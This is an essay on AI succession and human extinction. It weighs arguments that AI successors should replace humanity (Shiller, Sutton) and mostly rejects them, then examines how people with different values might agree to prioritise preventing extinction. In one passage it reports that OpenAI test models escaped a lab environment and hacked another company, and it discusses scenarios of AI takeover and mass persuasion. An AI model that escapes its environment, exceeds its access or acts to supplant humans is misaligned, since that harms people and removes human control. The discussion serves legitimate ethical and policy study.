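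Scheffler says that if he had to choose between dying sooner while humanity survived and living longer as the last person on Earth, he would choose to die sooner without hesitation. Many people might agree, and in a choice that stark, they would put humanity's survival before almost everything else. The woman of 85 has only her savings to give, and giving them might lower the risk of extinction by one part in a billion. Someone who cared about very little except humanity's future might still give them all to AI safety. But she also cares about a choir, and could reasonably leave her savings to it.

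## Would an impartial good favour humans over AI successors?

The woman who founded the choir wants people to go on singing after she dies. Suppose that in 150 years there are no people, but there are machines that sing better than her choir ever did, love music more and never fall ill. She might feel that something had gone badly wrong, but someone who judged impartially, looking only at how much good the world contained, might think this outcome was rather good.

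An impartial good gives everyone a reason to promote whatever is good, and humans may not be the best way to produce it. An *AI successor* is an AI system, or a population of them, that replaces humanity and supposedly carries on what matters. If a successor could produce more good than humans can, an impartial good might count against human survival, even though people often worry that the case for survival depends on one.

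### How "humanity" can survive without humans

Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life". As Torres points out, a superintelligent AI could fit that description, so if it killed every member of *Homo sapiens* and took over the planet, "humanity" in Bostrom's sense would not have died out. In a passage Torres quotes, Greaves and MacAskill use a narrower test, counting as "human" any descendants with moral status at least comparable to ours, "even if they are non-biological". Ord's "humanity" also includes any new kinds of moral agents that people create.

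These definitions are wide for a sensible reason. Few people would call it a disaster if our descendants slowly evolved into a new species over a million years. But Sauchelli notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that the definition then has to include such descendants while excluding the AI systems people fear.

An AI that killed all eight billion people could still cause an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because he also counts the permanent loss of a desirable future. It would qualify if it then made paper clips forever, but it might not if it filled the galaxy with happy digital minds. So two people can agree that "human extinction" must not happen even if one wants humanity to continue and the other is trying to build AI to replace it.

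The estimates used in the standard case already lend support to replacing humans. Bostrom estimated 10³⁴ years of life for biological humans and 10⁵⁴ for minds that run on computers. If each year is worth the same, a future with only biological humans would contain 10⁻²⁰ of the value it could have had. On the Total View, that is almost as great a loss as extinction. The digital minds might be copies or descendants of people, but the total would be the same if they had no connection to us.

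### The case for stepping aside

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* starts from a principle many people accept, that we shouldn't improve our own lives if future generations would lose far more than we gain. For example, it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for profit. This seems true even though the people who suffer from the heat would never have existed under a different climate policy, because different couples would have met and had different children.

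He then argues for a matching principle about benefits, which he calls the *Future Beneficence Principle*. On this principle, we should make later generations much better off whenever the sacrifice required of us is small by comparison, even if different people will exist as a result.

1. Human lives are far from the best possible, because evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not they made them happy. People grow old, fall ill, want things they can't have and treat each other cruelly.
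2. We will be able to design artificial beings that live much better lives and use resources more efficiently.
3. Land, energy and materials are limited, so whatever supports humans can't support these beings.
4. So we should let humanity die out and leave the resources to them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity would end because people chose to have artificial children, or because each generation was much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. Shiller calls replacing ourselves the "good and decent thing" to do, but he doesn't say that having a baby would be wrong.

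Shiller thinks designing good lives from scratch will probably be easier than improving humans, whose bodies and minds didn't evolve to be easy to fix. Improved humans would also still need food and space. For those who value humans because they add variety to the world, he suggests keeping a token number in small communities.

His argument is least convincing where it moves from harms to benefits. He says that when our choices determine who will exist, a duty not to lower wellbeing can only be a duty not to choose the lower overall level, which is the same as a duty to choose the higher one. But another explanation of why it is wrong to heat the planet is that we owe the people who come after us a decent life. Parents who gamble away the rent fail their children, but parents who feed, house and love their children don't fail them just because the children could have been happier. Someone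 who holds this view can condemn climate damage without feeling any pressure to hand the Earth to happier machines.

A person-affecting view also blocks the argument, since failing to build the machines wouldn't be bad for anyone. The argument is harder to reject for people who accept the Total View, including many who use that view to argue that preventing extinction should come first.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is a prominent advocate of accepting AI succession. He told the podcaster Patel that no government or organisation can impose a single plan on humanity, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. From this he concludes that digital intelligence, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed us.

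These claims predict a transfer of power, which people might survive, but they don't show that the transfer would be good. Death is inevitable too, and doctors still treat patients. Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming succession. He told Patel that, from "the point of view of the universe", it would be the fourth great stage, after dust, stars and life. In his view, living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". In a National University of Singapore account of one of his lectures, *Experience beats knowledge*, he describes the outcome as an "unalloyed good" for the world.

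Sutton's phrase echoes Sidgwick, who used it to make a different point. In a passage quoted in *Science and Speciesism*, Sidgwick says that from the universe's point of view, one individual's good matters no more than another's. By that standard, a machine's happiness would count as much as a human's. Its intelligence wouldn't strengthen its claim, and if it felt nothing, it would have no claim at all. Sutton doesn't explain why a more advanced stage of the universe would be better if nobody in it were better off.

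Sutton is also less confident about universal goods than his language suggests. When Patel proposed giving AI prosocial values, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on. He wants change to be voluntary, and thinks it would be "aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one person wants. But the same objection applies to a company that builds humanity's successor without asking anyone else.

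### What would have to be true?

If the machines felt nothing, replacing humans with them would be a disaster on almost any further-loss view, because no one would be left to enjoy anything. Shiller assumes that artificial minds can be conscious and have every other morally relevant trait we choose. He defends this only briefly, arguing that artificial neurons could do whatever ours do. He also calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had succeeded in creating such minds.

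The machines' lives would also have to be good. Shiller assumes that designers could leave out human vices fairly easily, making minds that are wise, caring and emotionally stable. But conscious machines could have terrible lives, for instance if their makers trained them through something like pain.

A small calculation shows how these doubts affect the impartial case. Suppose the future is worth 1 if humans keep the Earth. If they hand it over, it is worth *k* if the machines have good lives, −*k* if they have equally bad ones, and 0 if they feel nothing. If *p* is the probability of good lives and *q* the probability of bad ones, replacement has the higher expected value only if

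(*p* − *q*)*k* > 1.

If *k* is 3, *p* is 50% and *q* is 10%, the left side is 1.2 and replacement is narrowly better. If *q* is 20%, the left side is 0.9 and humans should stay. But with Bostrom's figures *k* is about 10²⁰, so replacement would be better even if *p* exceeded *q* by a tiny amount.

Even then, an impartial person would have good reason to wait before letting AI replace humans. Once humans are gone, nobody can bring them back if the machines turn out to feel nothing. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, a century of research into machine consciousness would take a ten-millionth of that time.

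The argument also gives little reassurance to anyone who expects AI to kill us by accident, because Shiller imagines careful designers who can choose what their creations will be like. In the disasters that safety researchers fear, developers have failed to give a system the goals they wanted, so they probably haven't made sure that it is happy either.

Finally, replacing people would have to wrong no one. The thesis avoids killing, but if couples decide for themselves whether to have children, even a few communities that keep having them would prevent humanity from dying out. Shiller doesn't discuss this, but someone would have to persuade or stop those communities to finish the replacement.

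On the Total View, violent replacement could also be the better outcome, because 8.3 billion early deaths are a tiny loss compared with 10⁵² possible lives. To rule this out, a believer in the Total View has to add another principle, such as a right not to be killed. People who object to an AI catastrophe because it would kill them or their children already have a reason to reject violent replacement.

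### Better with no one at all?

Other impartial arguments favour extinction without any successor. David Benatar's rests on an asymmetry between pleasure and pain, which Torres summarises as follows.

| | If people exist | If no one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad |
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good |

Benatar argues that existence brings both good and bad, whereas non-existence brings something good, the absence of pain, and nothing bad. He concludes that it is better not to come into existence, and that a world without people would be better too. An obvious objection is that if the absence of pain is good when nobody is there to feel relieved, it is hard to see why the absence of pleasure isn't bad when nobody is there to miss it. Taken strictly, his argument also implies that it would be better not to start a wonderful life that included a single toothache.

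Benatar's asymmetry also counts against most AI successors, because a machine that can feel pain would have been better off if nobody had built it. Shiller cites Benatar on how bad human lives are, but anyone who accepted Benatar's reasoning would want to leave the Earth empty instead of filling it with happier minds.

Other writers give suffering special weight without using this table. The philosopher Simon Knutsson thinks an empty world is the best one possible, although he wouldn't call it good. Others base this conclusion on the state of the world. Torres, who has some sympathy with this reasoning but isn't a pro-extinctionist, lists evils that would end with humanity, including about 25,000 deaths a day from hunger and related illnesses. But those deaths are a stronger argument for feeding people, since food would prevent them and leave the survivors with lives that most of them want.

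Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, asks whether you should deflect an asteroid that would end all life on Earth. He borrows a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, which is to judge an outcome by imagining living through all the experiences in it. Crisp wouldn't choose to live through every pain and pleasure still to come. He also thinks it is reasonable to hold that an hour of torture by electric shock is so bad that no amount of pleasure could make up for it. If so, letting the asteroid hit might be best. He claims only that extinction might be good and that the question deserves much more attention.

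Torture victims say that people who haven't experienced such pain can't imagine it, so Crisp may be right that we underestimate it. But most people live as though some pleasures justify some chance of agony. A man who drives to a restaurant accepts a tiny risk of burning to death in his car. If an hour of agony outweighed every possible good, he should stay at home, unless he may ignore very small risks. Lewis's test may also exaggerate the problem, because it puts all the world's pain into one life, which nobody will ever have to live.

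The asteroid would end all suffering on Earth, but an AI system that killed only humans would leave billions of animals alive and might create new minds that could suffer. So even someone whose only aim was to reduce suffering could have strong reasons to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Like most pro-extinctionists, Benatar rejects killing. He even thinks it might be justified to create some new people so that the last generations suffer less. A few radical environmentalists call for killing everyone, but Torres treats them as rare exceptions.

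AI could make it harder to tell whether people had chosen to die out. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to accept Benatar's argument and stop having children. If it used good arguments and no coercion, people with an equivalence view would presumably have no objection. But a system that could persuade everyone of this could probably persuade them of almost anything, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the arguments were good.

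### Taking our own side

Crisp ends by quoting Bernard Williams, who wrote that if we had an adequate idea of all the suffering in the world and really guided our actions by it, "surely we would annihilate the planet if we could". Williams drew a very different lesson from this. According to Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, he was attacking the idea that we should judge right and wrong by imagining an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering. Such an observer would experience "an unendurable nightmare", and Williams thought no sane human life could follow the observer's example.

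In "The Human Prejudice", Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. Humans matter more *to us*, and he thinks we need no further reason to give each other special consideration. Rescuers who hear that a human being is trapped in a burning building don't ask how intelligent she is before they go in. Philosophers who would rather protect rational or self-aware beings have to explain why those qualities matter. If they say that the qualities matter to us, so does being human. If they say that the world is better with them in it, Williams accuses them of imagining that our qualities are "being cheered on by the universe".

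Williams also imagines aliens who are wiser and better than us and who conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. He thought that people who rejected loyalty to their own species might end up as collaborators with the aliens, and he compared those who resisted to a people defending its culture against a group that wants to absorb it. If we replace the aliens with AI systems, this becomes a reply to Sutton. We could still take our own side even if the machines were better than us by some impartial standard.

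Critics call this *speciesism*. The philosopher Peter Singer, quoted in *Science and Speciesism*, defined it as prejudice in favour of one's own species and against others. Shiller makes the same charge against people who reject his thesis because they are attached to humanity. He says such attachments also lead people to favour their own sex, race or subculture.

Williams thought favouring humans differed from racism because racists usually try to justify themselves with false claims, for instance about intelligence, whereas people who care about humans as humans don't usually look for a further justification. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replies that racists could stop giving reasons too, and their racism would be no better. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and never said the difference proved that favouring humans wasn't a prejudice. But if it doesn't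 prove this, the critics' objection still needs an answer. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes on Williams's essay, asks which group loyalties are acceptable.

One answer is that declining to build happier beings to replace us hurts none of them, because they will never exist, whereas racism is terrible mainly because of what it does to people who exist. A mother saving her own child before a stranger's isn't much like her stealing a stranger's medicine for her child, and it is even less like her declining to have a second child who might be happier than her first.

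This defence would be weaker if conscious machines already existed. They would have interests of their own, and switching them off to save electricity would harm them. Loyalty to humans wouldn't excuse tormenting machines, just as Williams thought it didn't excuse ignoring animal suffering. That loyalty would support refusing to die out for them or to let them kill us, but it wouldn't justify keeping every resource for ourselves.

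Savulescu also objects that people can think suffering is bad without believing in a cosmic order. Grau accepts this, but says that valuing rationality or the ability to feel has no firmer foundation than valuing humanity. If that is right, neither side can prove that the other is mistaken. Williams's defence works for people who feel loyal to their species, as most people probably do, but it gives no reason to someone like Sutton, who told Patel that we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring or as "not us".

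### When the impartial reasons turn around

Handfield, in *A good exit*, argues that the most important reasons to prolong the species are partial. He uses a simple model in which the wellbeing of generation *i*, when there are *n* generations in all, is

*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*).

Here *p* stands for private goods, such as good meals and freedom from pain, which a generation produces and enjoys itself. The shared goods, *s*, are those it gets when later generations carry on its projects. The choir's founder gets private goods from singing and shared goods when later singers keep the choir going.

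Each generation therefore has a reason to want another to follow it. But suppose the next generation would be the last and would live in constant hunger, with private goods of −5. Suppose also that its existence would add 2 to the present generation's shared goods. The present generation would gain from having children, but the world as a whole would be worse. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict between partial reasons to go on and impartial reasons to stop.

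Handfield thinks it will almost certainly happen if humanity lasts long enough. People might leave the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, but eventually the universe will run out of usable energy. The impartial reasons reverse only when *all* later generations would have wretched lives, because ten or twenty bad generations could still lead to many good ones. So his argument gives no reason to accept extinction this century, even if the next few decades look grim.

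However, AI successors could bring the reversal forward. If machines could use the Earth's resources to live much better lives than ours, a believer in the Total View might have reason to end humanity while human lives were still going well. The choir's founder would still have her partial reasons to object.

Handfield considers several possible impartial reasons for keeping humans even when something better is available, and finds most of them weak. One is that it is good for great art to last longer, whether or not anyone sees it. But he thinks it clearly wouldn't be worth letting someone get a painful kick in the shins so that the Uffizi's paintings could survive for longer after the last human had died.

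A more promising candidate is what the philosopher G. A. Cohen called conservatism, the view that we have reason to keep a particular valuable thing even if we could replace it with something better. For example, a town can have good reason to keep its medieval bridge when engineers offer a finer one. On this view, humanity's value would give everyone, not just humans, a reason to preserve it. This reason would be impartial, but unusual in that it favours protecting what already exists over producing as much value as possible. Frick's comparison of humanity to a great work of art supports a similar conclusion. But Cohen accepted that other reasons can outweigh the reason to preserve, and Handfield thinks that in the distant future the misery of continuing would outweigh it.

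### Could an AI be one of us?

If an AI could be one of us, loyalty to our own kind might not favour humans over machines. According to Sauchelli, whether an AI could be one of us depends on what we are. *Animalists* think each of us is a biological organism, so no computer could be one of us. Others think we are minds, and point out that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would seem to go with it. On their view, an AI with the right kind of mental life might be one of us, if that mental life doesn't require living tissue. Sauchelli doubts that current AI systems qualify, because he isn't convinced that digital machines could have the relevant kind of consciousness.

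He also questions Finneron-Burns's claim that humanity must include human bodies because it matters to us that our own kind carry on. He thinks we need a good reason to value kinship before we let it guide policy. Williams would reply that we don't need one, and many parents would say the same about their children.

Partial concern can also extend to machines. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that human-like artificial beings could make our lives more meaningful by carrying on after us, much as Scheffler thinks later generations do. Handfield similarly thinks that cultural continuity matters more than biological descent. If distant aliens happened to write the symphonies our descendants would have written, that would not benefit us, because the aliens would lack the connection to us that an AI would have if it had learned its music from the choir's founder.

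But calling an AI system one of us wouldn't make it safe or good. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the Nazis were human, and nobody would be comfortable handing them the future. Calling an AI one of us also wouldn't excuse killing people already alive. The choir's founder might gladly leave her sheet music to a machine that loved singing and still want to stop it killing her grandchildren.

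## Can people who disagree about the good agree to put prevention first?

The choir's founder and Richard Sutton would presumably both object to a machine that killed everyone next year. They could therefore support the same law to prevent this, even if they went on arguing for years about whether machines should inherit the Earth.

People who disagree about what is good often agree on laws. A Christian and an atheist can both vote for a speed limit without agreeing on why death is bad. If people can agree in the same way about extinction from AI, a society could make preventing it a priority even though its members share no theory of value. How well this works depends partly on what they have to agree on.

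### Agreeing on a principle or on a measure

A pastor may believe that God made human beings in his image. A nationalist may care above all that his people and their language continue. A moral anti-realist thinks nothing is objectively good, but she may want her daughter to grow old.

The American philosopher John Rawls used the term *overlapping consensus* for agreement in which people with incompatible religious or moral outlooks endorse the same principle of justice, each for reasons from their own outlook. Suppose the principle is that nobody may take a serious risk of killing everyone. The pastor accepts it because God forbids murder, the nationalist because his nation would die with the rest, and the anti-realist because she wants to protect her daughter. This kind of agreement doesn't require all three to want the same thing, unlike Hart's rules, which start from a shared wish to live.

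Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. If the nationalist supports the principle only because a rival country has better AI, he will drop it once his own country takes the lead. To join an overlapping consensus, he has to accept that the principle binds his own country too. He has good reason to, since an AI system that escaped control in his own capital would kill his people as surely as a foreign one would. But this reason will persuade him only if he believes that his own country's engineers could lose control, which a nationalist may be slow to accept.

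The pastor might be sure that God won't let humanity die out before the appointed time. She could then accept the principle and still think nobody is in danger of breaking it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more limited kind of agreement, the *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people settle on a particular decision without agreeing on the principles behind it. Judges do this when they rule for the same side for different reasons. Suppose a government proposes that inspectors test every very large AI system before its developer can release it. The pastor supports this because some lonely members of her church have fallen in love with chatbots, and the nationalist supports it because he wants to know what foreign companies are selling to his army. Only the anti-realist is thinking about extinction, but the other two can vote with her even if they find her fears absurd.

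Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea of incompletely theorised agreements to AI policy. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased software, to cooperate with those who worry about much more powerful future systems. They think such agreements suit cases where people need to act urgently and can't expect to resolve their differences in time, and they say these agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. One of their examples is a rule against secretly using AI to shape citizens' beliefs and behaviour. Someone worried about surveillance today could support that rule, and so could someone who fears that a future ruler will permanently fix a society's values.

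Stix and Maas also point to the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. In the early 2000s, by contrast, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public and, Stix and Maas think, missed a chance to influence policy. A few hand-picked cases can't show that agreement among experts made the difference. But the treaty does show that two enemies can accept a limit on dangerous technology while disagreeing about almost everything else.

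These agreements can break unexpectedly, because nobody has worked out where the parties stop agreeing. If inspectors learned how to certify a superintelligent system as safe, the anti-realist might be satisfied, but the pastor would still object to machines that pose as friends. The nationalist might withdraw his support if the government proposed a treaty that let foreign inspectors into his country. Stix and Maas also warn against agreeing on phrases too broad to act on, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". People would then stop arguing about their principles but still have no policy.

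### What people have signed

The statement that Bengio and others signed in May 2023 has some of this vagueness. The signatories called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but didn't say what anyone should do about it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of three rival companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic), philosophers, climate scientists, AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. No leader of Meta signed. The signatories varied in profession and commercial interest, but most were experts of some kind. The company heads could sign the statement and keep building more powerful AI, as they did.

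In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, published a more demanding statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the supporters. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) adds President Obama's former national security adviser, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter.

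The pastor and the nationalist would find people like themselves on that list. The signatories had different reasons for signing. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, called creating superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt mentioned AI that grooms children. Stuart Russell was thinking of extinction, which isn't mentioned in the statement. He also said the statement wasn't a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. If scientists one day agreed that a superintelligent system was safe, Russell might be satisfied, while Moore might still think building it was wrong.

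On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules the world would need to control the pace of automated AI development. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that, a week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company. The letter soon had more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

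The signatories asked for the means to slow down if it became necessary, not for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who disagreed even about that. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned response would be better than a panicked one. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without accepting any particular view of the danger.

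Only one of these texts names extinction, and it proposes no action. The two that propose action don't mention extinction, and none of the texts ranks prevention above healthcare or the relief of poverty. This is typical of incompletely theorised agreements. Campaigners can recruit more people by saying less about why they should join, but they can't then claim that everyone who joined puts extinction first.

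Competition gives AI companies a reason to want an agreement to slow down, even if they care about different things. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no single company can risk slowing down alone. Suppose, for illustration, that two racing companies together create a 10% risk of killing everyone. If only one slows down, the risk falls to 9% and that company loses its customers. If both slow down, the risk falls to 2% and neither falls behind. Each company could prefer that both slow down and still refuse to go first. They can make this deal without sharing a theory of value, as long as each can check that the other is keeping it.

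### What the public says

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release cites a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. In the poll that accompanied the October 2025 statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo.

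Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that doesn't follow from the poll. A summary of the poll quoted in a discussion of plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes the status quo as "fast, unregulated development". A person could reject that, or have no opinion on it, and still want her country to build superintelligence first. The institute was also campaigning for a prohibition when it published the results. The 64% is more relevant, but it doesn't show what those people would give up to prevent extinction.

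In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample about extinction from any cause. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years. Most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good.

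Whether people put prevention first depended on how the researchers asked. Of 185 Americans asked whether reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", 62.7% agreed. Another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other aims, and it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of better transport and fewer car crashes.

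The 185 Americans also estimated the chance of extinction this century and said how high it would have to be before prevention should come first. Their median estimate was 5% and their median threshold was 30%. In a Chinese sample, the medians were 15% and 40%. Among the Americans, 71.4% gave a threshold above their own estimate, which implies that prevention shouldn't come first, but 62.7% had agreed that it should, so at least a third of the Americans gave both answers.

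Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's minds in two experiments. In one, they first asked some participants how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. Thinking about the city lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but people gave prevention about as much weight against other issues as before. In the other, people took a short course on multiplying the size of a loss by its probability. The course lowered their estimates of the risk, but it didn't make them give prevention more priority either.

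People who received neither treatment slightly favoured preventing extinction over other issues in the first experiment, and slightly favoured the other issues in the second. So their priorities may not be very stable. All these surveys date from 2022 to 2024, and people may have changed their minds since.

### Do people mind the deaths or the lost future?

If most people oppose extinction because of the deaths, campaigners can appeal to them without mentioning future generations. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether they do by turning Parfit's comparison of peace and two nuclear wars into an experiment. Participants considered a world with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which gap was bigger. The researchers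 counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the gap between the two catastrophes.

They also tried several variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, they reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and in a fourth, they told participants that this future would be wonderful. The table shows how many people found extinction uniquely bad.

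| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

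On the basic question, most of the public disagreed with Parfit, as he had predicted. People who had made reducing existential risk their main cause mostly agreed with him, though the last column includes only 65 of them. The American and student studies repeated the British one, and most of the results held up, except that the American difference between the sterility question and the basic question could be due to chance. Coleman and colleagues, also including Caviola, later confirmed that most people think extinction would be bad, but they didn't repeat this comparison.

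Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and neglect the long term, and that more of them might agree with Parfit if they thought more carefully. They point out that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. But someone who held an equivalence view after careful thought would also say that the first 80% of deaths matter more than the last 20%. Even after the reminder about the long term, half of the British participants and about three fifths of the Americans gave that answer.

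It is also hard to tell what changed people's minds in the version with the wonderful future. Participants read that survivors' descendants would be much happier and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. They may have cared more about losing the culture than about the happy people who would never exist. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to future generations, and the pain of those dying.

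A campaign would probably be safest focusing on the deaths, because the nationalist, the anti-realist and most of the public already care about those. Appealing to the lost future as well might strengthen the case for some people, but most would need persuading that this loss matters more than the deaths.

### Do states already have a legal duty?

Most states have signed treaties that protect human life, so a lawyer may be able to make the case for prevention without first settling what is good. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

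1. Under the *precautionary principle*, states shouldn't delay preventing serious and irreversible harm just because scientists are uncertain about it.
2. This is a general principle of international law, so it applies to AI as well as to the environment.
3. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, but generally accept that the chance isn't zero.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. States must therefore regulate AI.

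The second step is open to dispute, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. The third step sets a very low threshold. Almost any new technology has some chance of causing a catastrophe, so courts would need to say how large or well supported a risk must be before the duty applies. Precaution can also support opposing policies. A ban on advanced AI, for example, might prevent one catastrophe but delay a vaccine that could stop another.

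Even if the argument works, it obliges states to do something about AI but not to put it first, since a child with malaria also has a right to life. Human rights treaties also mainly require a state to protect people under its own jurisdiction, so a Kenyan nurse might struggle to use them against a foreign government that lets its companies endanger her. The legal argument is most useful against a government that says it can't act until scientists agree.

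### How likely, at what cost, and who decides?

The pastor, the nationalist and the anti-realist could all agree that extinction would be terrible and still vote differently on AI bills. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. In the debate over existential risk, guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what would cause it. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as AI gradually improves, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible and that there will be no second chance.

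The guests of one podcast aren't a fair sample of humanity, and they often didn't state their values, so the language models had to infer them. But the example shows that people who share a value can still disagree widely about what to do. If LeCun is right, an international ban would give up a great deal for almost no benefit, and if Yampolskiy is right, even a strict safety test wouldn't be enough.

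People may mean different things by extinction. In Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, one participant put the chance of extinction this century well below 1%, partly because he counted surviving AI systems as a continuation of intelligent life. Another, who didn't think they would count, put it at about 90% without a global ban.

At the same event, MacAskill agreed that preventing extinction appeals to more people than other ways of improving the far future. He cited the value of a statistical life as a sign of how much Americans would pay to avoid extinction. Christopher Clay, another participant, doubted that the figure reflects public sentiment and thought it had more to do with a government's wish to avoid blame. Tremlett added that it is meant for choosing between investments and was designed for much smaller trade-offs than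 preventing a catastrophe. The surveys give them some support. The 185 Americans, who did not have to cut other spending, gave a median answer of 11% when asked how much of the world's income should go to reducing extinction risks. But when other people had to choose between real public aims, they put law and order ahead of reducing those risks.

Governments have also found it easier to describe the danger than to give something up to prevent it. Druzin and colleagues recall that in September 2023 Britain's deputy prime minister repeated that year's statement on extinction to the United Nations General Assembly. A few months later, the UN secretary-general called AI an existential threat. Yet President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt mainly with issues like fraud and cybersecurity, and President Trump later revoked it. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able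 to shut down some systems, but it doesn't directly address extinction. Nor does the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI.

By the summer of 2026 the US government had become willing to interfere with individual models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials examined its capabilities. The nationalist would probably approve. But export controls limit who can have a technology, so a government can enforce them and still want its own companies to build the most powerful AI. Slowing everyone down would require it to accept limits on those companies too. A Chinese nationalist might also wonder why *Pacing the Frontier* asked Washington to support the effort, and whether Washington would then set the pace for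 everyone.

The October 2025 statement's condition of "strong public buy-in" raises a similar problem, because it doesn't specify which public. The accompanying poll surveyed only Americans. Cremer and Kemp's citizens' assemblies could consult more people, but somebody would still have to decide whom to invite and what happens if assemblies in two countries disagree.

### Would agreement make the priority right?

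Nearly everyone could come to rank preventing extinction first and still be wrong about the objective good, if there is one, as whole societies have been wrong about slavery. Agreement between people with very different outlooks might still be some evidence that they are right, but weaker evidence if they agree only because they are all afraid of dying. If there is no objective good, their agreement can't be evidence of what it is.

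Agreement can still help justify what a government does, even if it can't show a private donor that AI safety matters more than malaria. Governments force people to pay taxes and obey laws, and Rawls thought citizens should be able to accept the basic reasons for this without adopting someone else's religion or philosophy. The pastor, the nationalist and the anti-realist could each accept a tax that funds AI safety to protect people now alive. If the government justified a much larger tax by appealing to 10¹⁶ possible future lives, two of them might reasonably ask why they should pay for a theory they reject.

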